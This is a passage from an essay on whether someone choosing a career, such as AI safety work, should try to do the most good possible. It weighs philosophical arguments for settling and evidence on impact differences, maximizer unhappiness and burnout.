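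A commenter improved on the diagram by suggesting that people whose lives are already hard may reasonably refuse to give up any more, no matter how much impact it would bring, while people whose lives are going well can trade more freely. This avoids the problem with a fixed minimum, which is that impact decides everything above it.

None of these writers can tell the engineer how much weight to give each goal. Wise's budgets could be any size. Greenberg suggests varying the details of a conflict in thought experiments until the right balance becomes clearer, but this mainly helps people discover what they already prefer.

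### Accepting less good

Ord would replace "doing the most good that we can" with "doing most of the good that we can". He says that in a choice between saving 1, 99 or 100 lives, the important difference is between 1 and the other two. A strict maximizing theory mistakenly groups saving 99 with saving 1, because it counts only saving 100 as right.

His main argument is that the last step to the maximum requires large sacrifices for little gain. A swimmer who starts to take the sport seriously eats better, trains better and feels better. If the swimmer then goes all in, the only ways left to get faster are those they had been avoiding, such as dropping friends, risking injury and perhaps taking steroids. People use the options that require the least sacrifice first, so the remaining ones do more harm for less benefit. Suppose that putting a fraction x of one's life into a goal achieves 100(1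 − (1 − x)²) points. Then 80% achieves 96 points and 100% achieves 100, so committing the remaining fifth adds only 4 points and leaves nothing for anything else. Hospitals have the same problem when they pursue waiting-time targets so far that they rush patients through at the expense of care.

The formula assumes that returns diminish all the way to the top, which may not be true in competitive swimming. If only the winner gets a medal, the last half second may be worth more than all the earlier improvement. 80,000 Hours believes that a few people produce much of the value in research and entrepreneurship, and in such fields easing off near the top could greatly reduce the good a person does. Ord does not recommend easing off by much. He told the conference that doubling the good one does matters as much as everything achieved so far, so it is worth trying for. He objects to fixating on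 getting from 99% to 100%. His argument gives the engineer a reason to refuse to work every Sunday, but not to take a job that does half as much good.

Moral uncertainty strengthens his case. Killing a million people to save a million and one is a gain of one life to a simple utilitarian, but an atrocity under almost every other moral theory, so anyone with some doubt about utilitarianism should refuse. Refusing gives up some of what utilitarianism counts as good, but it may not give up any good overall, so someone who wants to do the most good can also refuse. For people with no doubts, Ord has another argument, based on what he calls moral trade. Two friends who were about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns could instead send the $2,000 to a charity they both value, and each would think the world better for it. Someone who refuses to give up any part of their own goal is a poor partner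 for such deals, and EA consists of people with different goals who need to cooperate.

The same reasoning explains how a single overriding goal can be used to justify serious harm. If the goal is important enough, any particular lie or theft looks small beside it, and a person who recognises no other limits will be stopped only by their own calculation of the benefits and harms. This kind of fanaticism doesn't require vast numbers or tiny probabilities. Ord treats character as a multiplier on a person's impact, usually between −1 and +1. The scale of that impact can vary by a factor of thousands, so someone with a multiplier of −0.5 who increases their scale a hundredfold does a hundred times as much damage. Ord told 80,000 Hours before Bankman-Fried's trial that he did not know what had motivated Bankman-Fried, and noted that Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he heard of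 EA. Ord thought EA might still have encouraged him by being receptive to the idea that ten times as much money could do ten times as much good.

Ord grants that radical theories are less likely to repeat the prejudices of their time, and that utilitarians supported several reforms long before most people did. His argument is a reason not to break ordinary moral limits for a cause, but someone can accept it and still care intensely about one.

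Philosophers have also defended, as a principle, doing less good than one could. According to satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its results are good enough. Michael Slote, who argued for this view in the 1980s, described a hotel manager who offers a stranded family a free cabin. She picks the first one on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a better one is empty. Most people would think she has behaved well, but that may be because looking further takes effort. If she had the keys to that cabin and a better one in her hand, and gave the family the worse one for no reason, she would seem less kind.

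Ben Bradley based his 2006 attack on such cases. Suppose saving 50 people counts as good enough, and rescuers are about to save 100. If someone sabotages a boat so that they save only 60, the result is still good enough, so the theory seems to permit the sabotage. Chappell, who defended utilitarian principles against Karnofsky, has proposed a repair that limits how much effort people can be morally required to make. They must do at least as much good as they can with that much effort. Leaving the boat alone takes no effort, so sabotage is wrong. The engineer may decline a job that would take more willpower than anyone can reasonably ask of her, but if two jobs are equally easy for her, she must take the one that does more good. She is excused from doing more because of the burden on her, which only matters if her own life counts for something.

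### The people who go unhelped

The strongest objection to settling is that it leaves other people worse off without giving them a say. If the engineer takes a job that does half as much good, the people she would otherwise have helped go without. The forum critic who attacked "doing good best" hoped that EA could become like exercise, which most people do a little of and a few pursue professionally. The commenter who defended maximizing answered that he had once cared enough about exercise to spend 12 hours a week in the gym, and that he cared far more about children dying of disease.

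The critic's original post also said it would be wonderful if a quarter of college students gave 1% of their income. If incomes were equal, that would raise two and a half times as much as 1% of students giving 10%. But this argument favors moderation because it helps more people, so a maximizer can use it too. It also works better for donations than for AI safety research, where a thousand people doing a little may not replace one specialist.

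The philosopher Michael Cholbi answers the objection more directly in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. He describes Gina, a biochemist with two offers. She would enjoy basic research at a university, but she could probably do more good by lobbying for approval of a drug that would help hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks she is free to choose the university, because improving the world is a shared obligation and each person owes only the part that would fall to them if everyone contributed. In his view, people with comfortable lives and many options owe more than others, perhaps more than they expect, and anyone whose job falls short can make up the difference by volunteering or donating.

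Cholbi points out that other chemists could do the lobbying. If they would do it equally well, Gina's refusal doesn't harm the babies and a maximizer has no complaint, but the objection still holds if she would be much better at it. The idea of a fair share also has uncomfortable implications in emergencies. When two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, someone who has saved one child can hardly leave the second because they have done their share.

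His better argument is that the demand to maximize never ends. Once regulators had approved the drug, another company would have another drug, and a maximizer would have to tell Gina to put off the research again. He compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry, because both shape who a person becomes. Nobody thinks Truman must marry Stella, whom he likes but does not love, just because it would delight her whole family. The comparison is imperfect, since strangers' lives rarely depend on whom someone marries, but it shows that a benefit to others does not automatically decide how a person must live.

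The objection doesn't defeat the advice to stop searching or the advice to rest, because the engineer does more for the people waiting for help when she stops browsing job boards and sleeps. It does defeat a bare permission to do less good. If she would lose nothing by taking the better job, she has no answer to the people she leaves unhelped. She can still keep other goals. For example, she can refuse a move that would end her marriage, because her life and her husband's count too, but she has to admit that strangers will be worse off. The more people the job would help, the harder it is to justify refusing.

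## What the evidence says about impact, choice and burnout

When the engineer should stop searching depends on whether far better jobs exist and whether she could recognise one. 80,000 Hours' *This is your most important decision* argues that some of the career paths open to a reader probably have 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as much impact as others.

### How much careers differ

Nobody appears to have measured the impact of a large sample of careers. The argument relies instead on how much output varies among people in the same field and how much results vary among approaches to the same problem.

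80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. The gap is larger among startups. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. But 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), which summarises the same review, reports that in many ordinary jobs the top 10% produce only about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. The gaps are widest where the work is complex and independent, where one product can reach any number of people, and where success attracts more success. This last effect can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in sales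 or citations, so the figures overstate how much people differ in ability.

They may also reflect luck. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal even though every ticket had the same expected value. 80,000 Hours accepts this and expects future performance to be less skewed than past data suggest. Its best evidence that performance is partly predictable comes from science, where school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications. In such fields, it says, moving from the 80th percentile of fit to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. However, publications are a rough measure of how much good someone does, and most careers have no comparable early test.

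The evidence on solutions is better, but early estimates can shrink substantially. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) starts from estimates for 107 health programmes in poor countries. The best 2.5% prevented about 52 times as much illness per dollar as the median programme and 11 times as much as the mean. Results in education, climate policy and American social programmes were similarly distributed. But mosquito nets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000 in the original data, while GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about 6. 80,000 Hours attributes most of that drop to errors in the first estimate and some of it to charities using up the best opportunities.

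After allowing for such errors, the organisation guesses that the best measurable programmes within a problem area are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and thinks the lower end more likely. It thinks problem areas differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The boldest claims about careers therefore depend heavily on the choice of problem, which has to be made mostly by judgement. Karnofsky disagrees about the size of the differences between problem areas, and doubts that AI is orders of magnitude more important than other fields.

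Part of the debate is about the exact shape of the distribution. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* fits a curve to a newer edition of the health data. On this curve, the share of programmes that reach a given level of cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to that level raised to the power 1.11, so about 46% of the programmes that reach any given level also reach twice that level. Taken literally, the curve implies that the best 1% of programmes would do about 63% of the total good. A goodness-of-fit test gave no reason to reject the curve (p = 0.79), but other skewed curves might also fit, since they are hard to tell apart statistically. The curve also describes the estimates, including their errors.

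In *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (March 2024), Sarah Weiler agreed that some actions do harm or have no effect, but denied that those that clearly help differ vastly in impact. Her example was the polio vaccine, whose inventors saved nobody until other people made it, distributed it and persuaded parents to accept it. Teachers, friends and colleagues had also shaped the inventors. If everyone involved gets a share of the credit, nobody's share is enormous. Weiler also worried that the power-law view can lead people to discount nurses, teachers and civil servants, to neglect collective action, and to move from "some actions matter more" to "some people matter more".

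Jeff Kaufman asked Weiler to compare two people in otherwise neutral jobs, one giving $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities and the other $1,000. Weiler agreed that the first does 100 times as much good. Within two weeks she added an appendix tentatively accepting that, for some decisions, the difference a person makes follows a power law. She still thought that uncertainty and other people's contributions flatten the distribution.

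Much of this dispute is about who gets credit for an outcome, which is a separate question from how much one person's choice changes it. Suppose a researcher and a distributor are both needed to save 100 lives. If the distributor is already committed, the researcher's decision to join saves all 100. The same is true of the distributor if the researcher is already committed, but the two cannot claim 200 lives between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains, would credit each with 50. If the distributor is committed, the researcher needs the figure of 100 when choosing a job. Weiler's point matters more when neither has committed. Each might then decide that joining alone would achieve nothing, so they need to ask what they should do together.

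In the replies to Weiler's critique, one commenter guessed that among people trying to do at least some good, the person at the 99.99th percentile has between 100 and 10,000 times as much impact as the median person. The commenter added that even if some of a person's options are only twice as good as others, finding them is worth a lot of attention.

### Choosing with poor estimates

This example uses invented numbers. Someone compares ten careers whose true values vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. They estimate each value with some error and choose the career with the highest estimate. If the values are natural logarithms of impact, adding 1 to a value multiplies impact by about 2.7. The last two columns compare the chosen career with a typical one.

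| Standard deviation of the error | Average estimate for the chosen career | Its average true value | Impact it seems to have | Impact it typically has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 5.6 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 8.8 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 31 times | 2 times |

With an error of 2, the chooser thinks they have found a career 31 times as good as a typical one. It is actually about twice as good, so they were still right to choose carefully. A few excellent careers pull up the average. Compared with that average, the chosen career is about three times as good with an error of 0.5 and just under twice as good with an error of 2.

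The skew in this example is moderate. The best 1% of careers would do about 9% of the total good, which is more than the top 1% produce in ordinary jobs but far less than they produce in startups. If the logarithms varied half as much and the estimates were equally poor relative to that variation, the chosen career would be only about 1.4 times as good as a typical one.

An error of 2 is also fairly realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between estimates and true values. 80,000 Hours reports a meta-analysis of a century of research on hiring tests, in which the best method, the structured interview, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. Predicting your own impact on the risks from AI is harder, because employers know what the job requires and are predicting only the next couple of years. If the error is 4, the typical gain falls to about 1.5 times.

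Better information helps more here than a longer list. With an error of 2, comparing twenty careers instead of ten raises the typical gain from 2 times to 2.3 times, while halving the error and keeping ten careers raises it to 3 times. This favours 80,000 Hours' advice to do small tests first, starting with a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping when the best guess no longer changes or the time set aside runs out.

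The model leaves out two things that matter in AI safety. First, it gives every career the same error. In practice, the options with the weakest evidence are the most likely to have greatly inflated estimates, and speculative AI work has weaker evidence than malaria nets. Second, it assumes that every career does some good. Of about 370 American social programmes in the data that 80,000 Hours collected, 19% made people worse off, and Karnofsky thinks the odds that one person's work on AI will help are barely better than even. Where harm is a real possibility, finding out whether a job helps at all can be more useful than ranking the helpful ones.

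### Whether seeking the best makes people unhappy

Psychologists have studied maximizing mostly as a habit of choosing. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) measured it with a questionnaire in seven samples. People who scored higher tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives. They also tended to have lower self-esteem and more depression, perfectionism and regret. In further studies, maximizers were less satisfied with things they had bought, compared themselves with others more often, and suffered more when others were doing better. They were also less satisfied after an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

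The study closest to career choice is *Doing Better But Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006). The researchers gave students a maximizing questionnaire in the autumn of their final year and followed them through their job search. Students with strong maximizing tendencies got starting salaries 20% higher than students with weak ones, but they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. The researchers attributed these effects to maximizers relying more on outside sources of information and fixating on options, including ones they never had.

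Both sides of the career debate can cite this result. An altruist might gladly feel somewhat worse to do 20% more good, since other people benefit. But impact is harder to compare than salary, so a search that finds better-paid jobs may not find more useful ones. The students also chose their own approach, and those who maximize may be more ambitious or more anxious to begin with. If so, telling them to settle might not make them happier, and telling satisficers to search harder might not raise their pay.

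Critics argue that the original questionnaire mixes wanting the best with finding decisions difficult. Someone who agonises over which film to rent can score as a maximizer without having unusually high standards, and the agonising could account for the unhappiness. Researchers who built a different measure concluded that maximizers may not be so unhappy. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* describes maximization as the goal of making the best choice, which leaves open how long a person searches or how much they worry.

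These scales do not measure maximizing in Karnofsky's sense, and even a strict maximizer can limit the search, as Lawsen advises. The studies therefore give the engineer more reason to avoid endless comparison than to avoid ambition.

Experiments on the number of options support the same conclusion. Schwartz and colleagues describe work by Iyengar and Lepper in which shoppers were more likely to buy jam or chocolates, and happier with what they chose, when they had 6 options than when they had 24 or 30. Students offered 6 essay topics were more likely to write an optional essay than students offered 30, and wrote better ones. These results may not apply to careers, and people also report feeling freer when they have more options. Still, someone who considers only a shortlist loses little if the twentieth career adds as little as it does in the illustration.

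### Strain among people working on large risks

In 2026, Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about his team's survey of people working on existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent reported six psychological challenges from a list. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said the challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

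These numbers are enough to take the problem seriously, but not to estimate how common it is. Even in a random sample, a figure of 59% from 60 to 110 people would have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. The survey was also voluntary, and people who had struggled may have been more likely to respond. If 30% of a field had experienced burnout and those people were three times as likely to respond, 56% of respondents would report it. On the other hand, people who burned out and left may never have seen the survey, which would make the figure too low. "Some experience with burnout" is also a looser standard than lasting exhaustion.

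The survey had no comparison group, so an EA Forum commenter offered a rough one from early-career academia. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In another *Nature* survey, of 6,320 PhD students, 49% said their university had a long-hours culture. A study of 302 Australian PhD students found that 42% frequently had imposter thoughts. The commenter thought competition for status, poor boundaries and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress in AI safety, and suspected that people in the field prefer to attribute it to the fate of the world because that is flattering.

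Another commenter countered that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety workers are about as distressed as academics despite not facing those pressures, the commenter argued, something else must be distressing them, and catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate.

The first commenter replied that many people in AI safety do face those pressures. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that temporary work is a large part of the field. Of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. Some fellowships pay well, but their fellows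 may have to apply for the next position within months, while a postdoc usually has a year or more.

A small survey in Australia and New Zealand fits this explanation. Among 37 people working in AI safety or hoping to, the biggest barriers were a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors, and about 72% felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. More than half of the respondents did not yet have a job in the field. Insecurity probably explains part of the strain, but nobody in the exchange could say how much. The academic surveys used different questions and sampled different people, and Greenberg's headline figures do not separate people on short contracts from those with permanent jobs.

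None of this shows that maximizing causes the strain. Greenberg's team asked about problems at work, and the percentages don't separate people who want to do the most good possible from people content to do enough. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that some of their clients live in a constant low-grade state of emergency, but a satisficer who reads the same news could feel that too. Rodriguez admitted that she wants to work harder partly so that people will admire her. Temperament may matter too, since worriers may be more likely to choose work on disasters. The impact obsession that some EAs describe in themselves is another plausible cause. To test it, researchers would need to compare people with different aims in similar jobs, ideally tracking them from before they took those jobs.

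The effect on output is equally uncertain. A forum writer used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to estimate how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health, and got 6–7%, with a range of about 3% to 13%. The writer suspected the true figure was higher, but the estimate is a rough calculation from little data. A commenter noted that the belief that the stakes are enormous produces hard work as well as anxiety. Removing that belief might therefore lose more work than it saved, although better management or longer contracts could reduce the strain without changing the belief.

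### Long hours and output

The evidence on hours is firmer, but it comes from very different work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel analysed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. Shell-making is repetitive and its output is easy to count, so the threshold for AI research could be higher or lower.

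Even a mild version of this effect weakens the case for a sprint. The earlier comparison was between three years at 60 hours a week and a steady 40. If each hour beyond the 50th in a week is worth half an ordinary one, the person working 60 hours does the equivalent of 8,250 hours before burning out instead of 9,000, and the steady worker catches up after a little over four years. If the first person recovers after a year off and returns at 40 hours a week, their lasting lead falls from 1,000 hours to 250, or about six 40-hour weeks.
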